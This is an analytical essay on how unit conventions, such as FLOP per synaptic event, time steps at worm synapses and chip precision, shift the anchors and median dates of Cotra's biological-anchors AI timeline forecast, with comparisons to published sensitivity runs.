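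Cotra's weights show how much the forecast as a whole responds. The neural network anchors have 65% of the weight and a response of 1.8 orders of magnitude. The lifetime and genome anchors have 15% and a response of 1. The evolution anchor has 10%, and it also counts as one for one if the convention applies to worms as well as people. The remaining 10% has no estimate attached, so the average covers the other 90%:

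(0.65 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 1) / 0.90 = 1.58

A tenfold change in the brain figure moves the requirement by about 1.6 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of nearly 40. This average is calculated from Cotra's published weights and ignores the cut-off. Epoch AI swaps the weights for the short and long horizons, but that doesn't change the average because the three horizons total 65% either way. The average is 1.7 orders of magnitude if α equals 1, and exactly 1 if the parameter count stays tied to the synapse count.

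The median of the combined distribution may not move by exactly the average, because it depends most on the anchors that have a lot of probability near it. The medium horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, and the genome anchor both lie close to the middle, so the shift should still be between 1 and 1.8.

The calculations above keep the weights on the anchors fixed, but some of Cotra's reasons for those weights also depend on the brain figure. The video-game model that would cost $200 million under the neural network anchors would cost only $2.25 million if the cost depended on the size of the genome. Nobody had built such a model. This was unsurprising at $200 million, but Cotra thought it was substantial evidence against the genome anchor, which implied a much lower cost. If synapses convert into a tenth as many FLOP, the cost under the neural network anchors falls 63-fold to about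 $3 million, and the same argument counts against them too. A lower brain figure would then be a reason to give more weight to the anchors that require more computation, which would partly offset the fall in the computing requirement.

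## How do unit choices enter the evolution anchor?

For the evolution anchor, the only one that doesn't use the human brain figure, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is closer to 2e16 seconds. She also calls the period a billion years, or 3e16 seconds, so the rounding leaves out a factor of two or three.

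She based the population size on nematodes, her stand-in for the average ancestor. An estimated 1e20 to 1e22 of them are alive at any moment, and she took the middle of that range. Her only support for 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is a footnote, where she notes that the species *C. elegans* has 7,500 synapses.

### Why the human figure drops out

Judged by computation per second, humans seem to matter almost as much as nematodes. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24 FLOP per second, compared with 1e25 for nematodes. If the estimate per person were ten times higher, humans would perform about seven times as much as nematodes.

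But there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of the period. Seven billion brains running for a century perform about 2e34 FLOP, less than a millionth of the total. Even if the human figure were a thousand times too low, correcting it would leave the evolution anchor almost the same. Other large-brained animals have been around for longer. Cotra relied on a survey of wild animal numbers, which implies that the animals with the largest brains perform about as much computation in total as those with very few neurons. Including the large-brained animals might double the anchor.

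### From 7,500 synapses to 10,000 FLOP/s

For the worm, dividing 10,000 FLOP/s by 7,500 synapses gives 1.3 FLOP per synapse per second. The same division for a human brain, with 3.3e14 synapses, gives 3. Both figures therefore imply roughly the same convention of about one event per synapse per second and one to three FLOP per event.

This convention doesn't fit *C. elegans* well, because many of the worm's neurons don't signal with spikes. They use graded signalling, in which voltage changes smoothly and the strength of the signal they pass on varies with it. A synapse that transmits continuously has no separate events to count, so "FLOP per spike" has no clear meaning for it.

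To simulate such a synapse, a programmer divides time into short steps and recalculates the signal at each step. Shorter steps therefore require more operations. The table below uses one multiply-accumulate, or two FLOP, per update.

| Convention for the worm | FLOP/s per worm | Evolution anchor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's round figure | 1e4 | 1e41 |
| One event per second, 3 FLOP each | 2.3e4 | 2e41 |
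| 100 updates per second | 1.5e6 | 1.5e43 |
| 1,000 updates per second | 1.5e7 | 1.5e44 |

Counting time steps instead of events raises the worm figure by a factor of 150 to 1,500, and the anchor rises by the same factor because the worm figure multiplies the whole total. This is much more than the factor of ten between 3 and 30 FLOP per event at a human synapse.

The steps only have to be short enough to capture changes that affect what the worm does. A one-millisecond step suits a spike, which lasts about that long, but is harder to justify for a voltage that changes more slowly. So 100 updates per second is the more plausible of the two rates, and ten might be enough for the slowest signals. However, two FLOP per update may be too few, and the calculation leaves out the neurons themselves.

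Applying 100 updates per second to the human brain would also raise its figure, to about 7e16 FLOP/s. But most human neurons spike, and a simulation can skip a synapse when no spike is arriving. It can't skip a synapse that is always transmitting, so using different conventions for the two species isn't necessarily inconsistent.

### Starting from energy instead

Another approach is to estimate how much energy was available to evolution and how much computation that energy could have powered. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) uses three versions of this method. It is a draft from a part-time mentorship project, published with a warning that it might not be fully fact-checked.

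Each version needs a figure for the number of FLOP per joule:

- The brain-energy version divides the FLOP/s of a human brain by the power the brain uses, about 20 watts.
- The caloric version divides the same FLOP/s by the power a person takes in as food, about 100 watts.
- The third version uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature.

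| Version | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric | 2e35 | 2e37 | 2e40 |
| Brain energy | 2e36 | 9e37 | 6e40 |
| Landauer's principle | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |

The first two versions still depend on counting synapses because they use the human brain figure, which Cotra's own derivation didn't need. If a different convention changed that figure tenfold, both results would change tenfold.

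Ahuja and Schmidt suggest that readers who accept their method could lower the anchor from 1e41 to about 2e40 FLOP. This compares the middle of Cotra's distribution (1e41) with their own upper bound (2e40). Their best guesses for the same two versions are about three orders of magnitude lower still.

The upper bounds also don't follow from the described method, which converts all the energy the Earth absorbed in a billion years into FLOP. The quoted energy budget is 4e24 joules a year, or 4e33 joules over the billion years. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule, which gives 2e47 FLOP. The caloric version gives 4e46. Both are two to three million times higher than the published bounds, so the calculation must have used a much smaller energy supply or a much lower figure for the brain's FLOP per joule.

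The method can't show that 1e41 is too high using the stated energy budget. At the brain's efficiency, the nematodes' 1e25 FLOP/s would need about 2e11 watts, roughly two millionths of the power the Earth receives. Even the highest time-step figure in the earlier table would fit within the budget.

### How many bits make a FLOP

The Landauer version avoids the human brain figure but needs a different unit convention. Landauer's principle gives a number of bit erasures, and the forecaster has to decide how many erasures count as one FLOP.

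Ahuja and Schmidt took the approach from Ege Erdil, who started with the Earth's annual energy budget and a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of empty space. That allows about 1e47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

- two to three orders of magnitude because each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- four to five because real physical systems are far less efficient than the Landauer limit
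- two to three because most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

This leaves about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. Using the smallest deductions throughout gives 1e46, and using the largest gives 1e43.

The first deduction is a convention about precision. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives about 1e-19 joules as the limit for a 32-bit FLOP under a "naive application" of the principle. That is the energy needed to erase about 32 bits at room temperature, one for each bit of the number. Erdil's range is 3 to 30 times higher than this limit. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet accompanying Ahuja and Schmidt's draft, divides the energy by the amount needed to erase one bit, so each erasure counts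 as a whole FLOP. The three conventions differ by up to a factor of 1,000, about the same difference as the choice between events and time steps makes for a worm's synapses.

### The cost of simulating the world

The evolution anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that neurons respond to an environment, so rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating that environment.

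Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the computation required for two of his examples. A computer that can run Minecraft performs about 5e11 FLOP/s, so running it for the whole of evolution would take 5e27 FLOP. A supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere would take 4e29 FLOP over the same period. Both are negligible next to 1e41 FLOP.

But one Minecraft world is far too small for 1e21 worms. Running a separate world for every 100 square metres of the Earth's surface would take about 2.5e24 FLOP/s, a quarter of the worms' own computation. Running one for every worm would take 5e32 FLOP/s and raise the anchor to 5e48 FLOP.

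The evolution anchor's estimate depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up. The blogger Meandering Moose made an extreme proposal, to simulate every atom in all living things and their surroundings at one FLOP per atom per second, which comes to 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think that rate is much too low, but they also doubt that every atom mattered.

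They list Erdil's 1e45 as another estimate for simulating the environment, but *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* gives it as a safe upper bound on the computation evolution itself performed. The distinction matters because simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process did, so the Earth's energy budget doesn't limit how much computation a simulation of the Earth would need.

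### Whether evolution was lucky

Evolution might normally need much more computation to produce intelligence than it used on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that observers will always find that intelligent life evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. If intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a billion billion, rerunning Earth's history once would almost certainly not produce it.

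A comment on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* estimates the size of the correction using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In that model, intelligent life needs *N* "hard steps", each of which normally takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all in time *T* grows as *T*^*N*. If the chance in ten billion years is about 1 in 10^20, success becomes likely only if the time is 10^(20/*N*) times longer.

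The correction is a factor of 100 with ten hard steps, about 2,000 with six, and about five million with three. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it as up to six orders of magnitude, which corresponds to slightly more than three hard steps.

The correction could also be zero. Hard steps should be spread roughly evenly through the Earth's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in the last ten million years, they evolved too quickly to have included a hard step. Another commenter on Erdil's post adds that octopuses, birds and humans developed fairly high intelligence independently, which suggests that any great luck came earlier, perhaps in the evolution of the neuron. Luck that early wouldn't affect the evolution anchor, which starts with the first neurons, and AI developers don't have to repeat the origin of life. This makes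 a correction near the top of the range unlikely.

### What could make it cheaper than evolution

There are also reasons to expect a lower requirement. Cotra mentions smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness as fairly simple ways to improve on natural selection. A thousandfold cut in the population would offset most of the time-step effect, even at its largest.

Ahuja and Schmidt also find the anchor's size hard to take seriously. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, which the anchor's worms would perform in two seconds. GPT-4 can do much that no population of worms can, so very little of the worms' computation can have gone towards anything like intelligence. Marius Hobbhahn, who argues that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, would reduce the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

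| Disputed term | Effect on the 1e41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Events or time steps for worm synapses | up 150 to 1,500 times |
| Length of the period | up two to three times |
| Number of nematodes | ten times either way |
| Simulating the environment | from almost nothing to 19 orders of magnitude up |
| Observer selection | from nothing to six orders of magnitude up |
| Improvements on natural selection | down by an unknown amount |

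The unit convention affects the total more than the population estimate does, but the environment or observer selection could affect it more. The convention also changes how much the environment matters. If a worm's nervous system takes 1.5e7 FLOP/s instead of 1e4, the computation needed to run a Minecraft world for every 100 square metres falls from a quarter of the worms' computation to less than a thousandth. The correction for observer selection is a ratio of times, so it multiplies the total by the same factor under any convention.

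### Why Cotra left the median at 1e41

Cotra raised the biological figure a thousandfold for the lifetime anchor. She made no such adjustment for the evolution anchor, although she thought there was a case for a lower median. Her distribution is centred on 1e41, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards smaller requirements.

She left the median alone partly for simplicity, since she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She also thought she might have underestimated evolution's computation. She had left out whatever came before true neurons, and for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Leaving the median alone was "an easy fudge" to make up for this. Finally, she wanted to give some weight to researchers who would expect the requirement to be higher than evolution's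 total.

Her remaining reason was that the long-horizon neural network anchor, at 1e38, was already fairly close to the evolution anchor. Lowering the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude would put it below the long-horizon one, which seemed odd to her because the evolution anchor assumes that developers have less efficient training methods.

This argument depends on how brain activity is converted into operations for both humans and worms. If the human brain figure were 100 times higher and the worm figure stayed the same, the long-horizon median would rise about 4,000-fold to 4e41, already above the evolution anchor. If the worm figure instead assumed 100 updates per second and the human figure stayed the same, the gap between the two anchors would grow from three orders of magnitude to five. Cotra could then have allowed for a process much more efficient than natural selection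 and still kept the anchors in the order she expected.

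## How many years of forecast is each convention worth?

A convention that makes the requirement larger delays the forecast until effective compute has grown by the same factor. With both measured in orders of magnitude, the delay is:

years moved = (response exponent × convention in orders of magnitude) / (yearly growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude)

The response exponent is 1.8 for the three neural network anchors and 1 for the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors. A convention that makes the brain compute estimate ten times higher therefore raises a neural network anchor's compute requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, this delays the forecast by 1.8 / 0.39 = 4.6 years.

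### How fast effective compute grows

The growth rates of spending, price and algorithms can be added together when each is expressed in orders of magnitude per year. On Cotra's trends after 2025, spending doubles every two years, which adds 0.15. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, which adds 0.12. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, which adds 0.12 at the middle of that range. The total is 0.39 orders of magnitude per year, so a tenfold combined increase takes about 2.6 years.

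| Growth of effective compute | Yearly factor | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends after 2025 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| The same trends once spending grows only as fast as GDP | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Davidson assumed | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Crox's figure from Epoch AI data | 10.7 | 1.0 |

The first figure doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. It is 2.4 years if algorithms double in efficiency every two years, and 2.7 years if they double every three. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years instead of two, which would make the figure 2.8 years.

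The last two rows come from Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but Cotra's trends after 2025 multiply to only 2.5. His figure may reflect the years before 2025, when she expected spending to rise much faster, from at least $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion by 2025. With her other two trends, that gives growth of roughly four times a year. Alexander may instead have mixed up two numbers, because he also uses 3.6 for the observed growth in raw computation. For dates after 2025, 2.5 is the safer figure for Cotra.

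The 10.7 comes from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox, which Alexander summarises. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Raw computation grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.0. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the same rate for algorithmic efficiency.

Part of the growth in raw computation came from longer training runs, a factor Cotra and Davidson left out. This source of growth can't continue for long. Hadshar reports that the forecasters she studied generally agree that runs of more than a few months are unwise.

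### The years for each factor

The table below applies the formula to five sizes of convention. In each cell, the first number is for an exponent of 1 and the second for an exponent of 1.8.

| Size of the convention | Cotra's trends | Spending tied to GDP | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.1 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| 10 times | 2.6 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 7.1 | 1.8 / 3.2 | 1.0 / 1.7 |
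| 40 times | 4.1 / 7.4 | 6.3 / 11.4 | 2.9 / 5.2 | 1.6 / 2.8 |
| 100 times | 5.1 / 9.2 | 7.9 / 14.2 | 3.6 / 6.5 | 1.9 / 3.5 |
| 1,000 times | 7.7 / 13.8 | 11.8 / 21.3 | 5.4 / 9.7 | 2.9 / 5.2 |

These figures come from arithmetic rather than published results, because no available sensitivity run changes only a unit convention. They assume that effective compute keeps growing at the same rate.

The factors from different conventions multiply, so their effects in years add. A tenfold choice and two twofold choices in the same direction make a factor of 40, which on Cotra's trends moves a neural network anchor by 4.6 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 7.4 years. If the two twofold choices go in opposite directions, they cancel and the shift is only 4.6 years.

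The exponent of 1.8 applies only to conventions that change the brain figure. A convention that changes the price of hardware has an exponent of 1 for every anchor, because it affects only how much computation a dollar buys.

If the work needs 32-bit arithmetic, a forecaster should use a V100's 32-bit speed rather than its faster 16-bit speed. This lowers H eightfold and delays every anchor by 2.3 years on Cotra's trends. Multiplying the brain figure by eight instead delays the neural network anchors by 4.2 years. The extra two years are a mistake, because using more bits for each number doesn't add parameters to the network.

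The next table applies the formula to the specific conventions from the earlier sections.

| Convention | Factor | Anchors it moves | Years on Cotra's trends | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation or two per multiply-accumulate, on the brain side only | 2 | neural network | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 8-bit or 16-bit speed of a chip | 2 | all | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Price with or without a utilisation of one third | 3 | all | 1.2 | 0.5 |
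| 32-bit or 16-bit speed of a V100 | 8 | all | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| One parameter per byte of genome or per base pair | 4 | genome | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 30 FLOP per synaptic event | 10 | neural network | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| One event or 100 time steps per second at a worm's synapse | 150 | evolution | 5.6 | 2.1 |

The years for the genome convention reflect the threefold change it makes in the requirement.

Cotra revised her own starting price by about as much as the largest of these hardware conventions. Her 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, halving every two and a half years, implies 4e17 in 2025. According to Hadshar, Cotra raised the 2025 figure to 3.8e18 in 2022, for three reasons:

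- The A100, the chip that replaced the V100, was two to three times more powerful.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used.
- Utilisation had risen from about a third to about half.

The revision is a factor of 9.5, so it brings every anchor forward by about 2.5 years on her trends. Better utilisation accounts for about five months of that.

### Why the growth rate falls over time

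Cotra put a ceiling on each of the three trends, so a tenfold increase in effective compute takes longer later in the century.

Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025, and its ceiling is 1% of the largest economy's GDP. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and Cotra assumed it would grow 3% a year. If spending doubles every two years, it reaches the ceiling in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion, and then grows 3% a year.

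The price of computation reaches its floor much later. A summary posted under Ajeya Cotra's announcement of the draft puts the maximum improvement at a factor of two million by 2100, and calls that figure "very unstable". Counted from the 2025 price, that improvement would let a dollar buy at most about 1e24 FLOP, a level it would reach by about 2078.

Cotra allowed algorithmic progress to reduce the compute requirement by two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium horizon anchors, four for the long horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. She reasoned that a requirement that is already low has less room to fall.

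For the medium horizon anchor, where algorithms double in efficiency every two years, these ceilings give four periods:

| Period | What is still growing quickly | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2042 | Spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency | 2.4 |
| 2042 to 2045 | FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency | 3.5 |
| 2045 to 2078 | FLOP per dollar | 7.5 |
| After 2078 | Nothing, and the budget grows with GDP | 78 |

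The same convention is therefore worth three times as many years in 2050 as in 2030, and far more after 2078.

The next table shows the year in which each anchor's median requirement becomes affordable under the 2020 version of Cotra's price forecast. It also shows the year if the biological figure (the human brain's FLOP/s, or the worm's for the evolution anchor) is ten times higher or ten times lower. For simplicity, the calculations assume that algorithms start improving in 2025 and that each trend continues at full speed until it reaches its ceiling. They also leave out the lifetime anchor's cut-off for budgets already spent.

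| Anchor | Ten times lower | Cotra's median | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2032 | 2037 | 2042 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2044 | 2049 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2039 | 2044 | 2057 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2050 | 2063 | 2076 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2078 | about 2150 |

The short horizon anchor moves five years in either direction, about what the formula predicts. The medium horizon anchor can move 13 years later but only five years earlier. It becomes affordable in 2044, just before its algorithmic gains run out, so developers have to meet any additional requirement almost entirely with cheaper hardware.

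The evolution anchor is even closer to a ceiling, because it becomes affordable just as the price of computation stops falling. Doubling the worm figure delays it by almost 20 years, rather than the nine months the formula gives, and a tenfold increase delays it by more than 70 years. The exact years aren't reliable, because they depend on where Cotra placed a ceiling that she considered very uncertain. But they show why a convention that matters little for the other anchors can delay this one past 2100.

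The choice of convention has little effect on near-term forecast dates. While effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase in a requirement just above today's budgets delays the date by about a year, and a twofold increase delays it by less than four months. If a developer can already buy enough compute to meet the requirement under either convention, the choice doesn't change the date.

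This fast growth may also reach a limit sooner than Cotra's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of AI compute because they still use only part of it. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast that supply grows, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If spending on training stopped growing while algorithms kept improving threefold a year and prices kept falling at Cotra's rate, effective compute would grow about four times a year. Raising the compute requirement tenfold would then delay the forecast by 1.7 years instead of one.

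*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that hardware progress will be slower than she assumed, with prices halving every three to four years. Over the next decade or so, this would make little difference to how many years a convention is worth. At a halving time of 3.5 years, an order of magnitude takes 2.8 years instead of 2.6. But after spending and algorithms have reached their ceilings, it takes ten years instead of 7.5.

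A commenter there who works in the chip industry argues that the slowdown could be much sharper. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If the fall in prices has depended on ever more expensive factories, a doubling time of 3.5 years could lengthen to about 20 years. Another commenter replied that newer factories also produce far more, so the cost of each chip has stayed fairly steady. The first agreed that output had risen but pointed out that a company still has to build a whole factory.

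### How far the overall median moves

The overall median of Cotra's forecast moves less than the medians of the most sensitive anchors. This is because the forecast combines all the anchors, and its median depends mostly on those with a lot of probability near it.

A tenfold change in the conversion moves the combined forecast by four years on Cotra's trends, using the average response of 1.58 orders of magnitude. It moves the forecast from a neural network anchor by 4.6 years. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the shifts are 1.5 and 1.7 years. These figures leave out the ceilings, which matter more here because Cotra's median of 2052 is well after spending reaches its limit.

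A rough reconstruction of Cotra's whole forecast gives an idea of the conventions' effect. It uses her medians, weights and ceilings, and gives each anchor a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, or five for the lifetime and evolution anchors. Her actual distributions are less regular.

| Brain and worm figures | Overall median | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 2042 | 65% |
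| Cotra's | 2048 | 52% |
| Ten times higher | 2059 | 38% |

The reconstruction's median is four years earlier than hers, which is close enough to show the size of the effect. A tenfold increase delays the median by about ten years. The medium and long horizon anchors each move back by about 13 years.

In this reconstruction, by the late 2040s developers can afford the computation required in about 85% of the lifetime and short horizon distributions, but in only about an eighth of the evolution distribution. Pushing the evolution anchor's median into the next century therefore hardly affects the overall median. The 10% probability that every anchor is too low doesn't change at all.

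Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor (hours to days) would barely change Cotra's estimates. In the reconstruction, that anchor's median is 2044, close to the overall median of 2048. But the medium-horizon median is more sensitive than the overall median to an increase in the brain figure, so using that anchor alone would exaggerate the effect of the convention.

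### What published sensitivity runs found

Several people have put different inputs into Cotra's model or a simplified version of it. None of them isolated the effect of a unit convention, but their results are useful for comparison.

Cotra ran the model herself with conservative and aggressive assumptions. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* says that under the conservative assumptions, developers don't come close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100. This fits the calculation above, in which that anchor barely becomes affordable before the price of computation stops falling.

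The comment's main criticism is that Cotra used single numbers for the growth of spending, hardware and algorithms, so her final distribution leaves out uncertainty about them. That uncertainty also affects how many years a convention is worth. Someone who is unsure whether effective compute will grow 2.5 or 10.7 times a year should also be unsure whether a convention that makes a tenfold difference moves a neural network anchor by 4.6 or 1.7 years.

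Hadshar tested these growth assumptions using forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. She replaced Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' median answers and kept the training requirements the same:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
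| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the requirement as algorithms improve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The median moved to about 2090, and the probability that the computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges gave medians from about 2065 to after 2100. Spending growth had the largest effect.

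The shift of about 40 years is far larger than the shift of about ten years from a tenfold change in the brain figure. But slower growth also makes the convention more important. With the superforecasters' inputs, effective compute takes nine years to grow tenfold once algorithmic gains run out. A tenfold increase in the brain figure would then delay the medium horizon anchor by about 16 years.

Hadshar also found that slowing algorithmic progress, from a halving time of 1.6 years to 2.7, made little difference to the result, probably because of the ceilings. Three orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress take 16 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one, so both finish long before 2090.

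Her result is a test of the model more than a forecast. The superforecasters themselves gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gave it about 35% with their inputs. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had already shown that their forecasts for 2024 were wrong about the price of computation and the largest training run.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* comes closer to varying the brain figure. It shows results for brains of 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s but doesn't assign probabilities to them. It leaves out algorithmic progress, so effective compute grows more slowly. Spending triples every three years at first, and the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. At those rates, compute grows tenfold in 3.5 years, slowing to tenfold in 7.7 years once spending reaches its ceiling of $1 billion or $100 billion. The hundredfold range for the brain therefore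 shifts the forecast by between 7 and 15 years for the lifetime requirement. Both growth rates also decline over time in most of its scenarios, which would make the range wider.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn changed the ratio of the model's FLOP/s to the brain's, the number closest to a unit convention. Cotra had set it at ten, while Hobbhahn's best guess was about a third and his aggressive estimate was a tenth. He argued that larger brains evolved to make up for scarce data, which is unrelated to how operations are counted. But for the genome and neural network anchors, the change has the same effect as lowering the brain figure about 30-fold, or 100-fold in the aggressive case.

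His median moved from 2052 to 2036, or to 2032 in the aggressive case. The smaller model doesn't explain the whole shift, because he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. On Cotra's trends, the formula gives a shift of about seven years in a neural network anchor for a 30-fold change. In the rough reconstruction, the same change moves the overall median by eight or nine years. On either estimate, the smaller model accounts for roughly half of the 16-year shift in his best guess.

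Hobbhahn's forecast also contains a real example of a unit choice. He assumed that the computation a dollar buys would take 2.8 years to double instead of 2.5, because he thought hardware progress was slowing. He later wrote that this was probably wrong because it relied on 32-bit speeds, while AI developers normally use lower precision and tensor cores. With his other assumptions, the slower rate delays the forecast by only three or four months between 2025 and 2036. But the effect of a convention that changes a growth rate accumulates, so the same mistake would cause a longer delay in a forecast that ran to 2090.

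## Is unit uncertainty small next to uncertainty about algorithms?

A unit error multiplies the requirement by a fixed factor. Cotra was also uncertain about algorithms, because she didn't know how efficient the methods of 2020 were compared with the brain or how fast researchers would improve on them. An error about the efficiency of 2020 methods also multiplies the requirement by a fixed factor, but the effect of an error about the rate of improvement grows every year.

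Uncertainty about the unit and uncertainty about algorithms each span more than a factor of ten. But Cotra's model caps how far algorithms can improve, so in that model the rate of improvement matters much less than an error in the unit.

### How efficient the methods of 2020 were

Horizon length accounts for most of the uncertainty about how much compute training would require. Cotra's range runs from one second to a billion seconds, so for the same brain estimate, the largest and smallest compute requirements differ by nine orders of magnitude.

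Most real tasks mix skills that play out over different lengths of time, and the effective horizon depends heavily on the mix. If 1% of the training examples must be year-long lessons, those alone bring the average above three and a half days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest lessons, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. With a share of 0.2 the effective horizon is 4.4 years, and with a share of 0.8 it is 15 minutes. Nobody knows the right share, and the requirement differs by a factor of about 150,000 between these two values.

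Some evidence favours short horizons. OpenAI's program for the video game DOTA played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes. Cotra attributes this to fast tactics that made up for mediocre strategy.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks the shortest horizon has been ruled out. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, which show that these systems can do work that takes people hours. But the length of a task isn't the same as the horizon length in training. If a model learns mostly by predicting the next word and can then do an hour of useful work, that is a reason to think training with short horizons can achieve more than Cotra expected.

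The lifetime anchor has no horizon length. Cotra expressed her uncertainty about its level as a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, which she based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress.

### Where Cotra's rate of progress came from

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source for it was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the earliest of them. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. Efficiency therefore improved about 1.7 times a year, which means the computation needed halved every 16 months.

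She had two other reference points. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Paul Christiano thought Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six domains was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than most of this evidence suggested, with a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. That is roughly 1.3 times a year. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she gives these reasons:

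- Image recognition and optimisation are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, so researchers could work on the benchmark directly.
- Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could reduce its cost only indirectly, by improving other models.
- Such a model might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust in the opposite direction.

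Alexander thinks the adjustment was in the wrong direction because matching AlexNet was an easy task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements there, but many remained to be found at the frontier. He says later research showed that the measured speed of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

Chess shows why the choice of task matters. In a comment that Alexander reproduces in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, Christiano says that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the program that won it. Over roughly twenty years, that is a gain of about 1.2 times a year, even slower than Cotra's rate. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, the gain is far larger, because the 1995 program basically couldn't reach that standard with any realistic amount of computation.

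### What later studies found

Later estimates are higher and differ from one another. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to predict text at a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the threefold figure alongside a gain of only 1.3 times a year in computation per dollar.

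*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and uses it to estimate algorithmic progress in two ways. It measures how much less computation later models needed to reach a given capability, and how much more capable later models were at a given computing budget. Its headline estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

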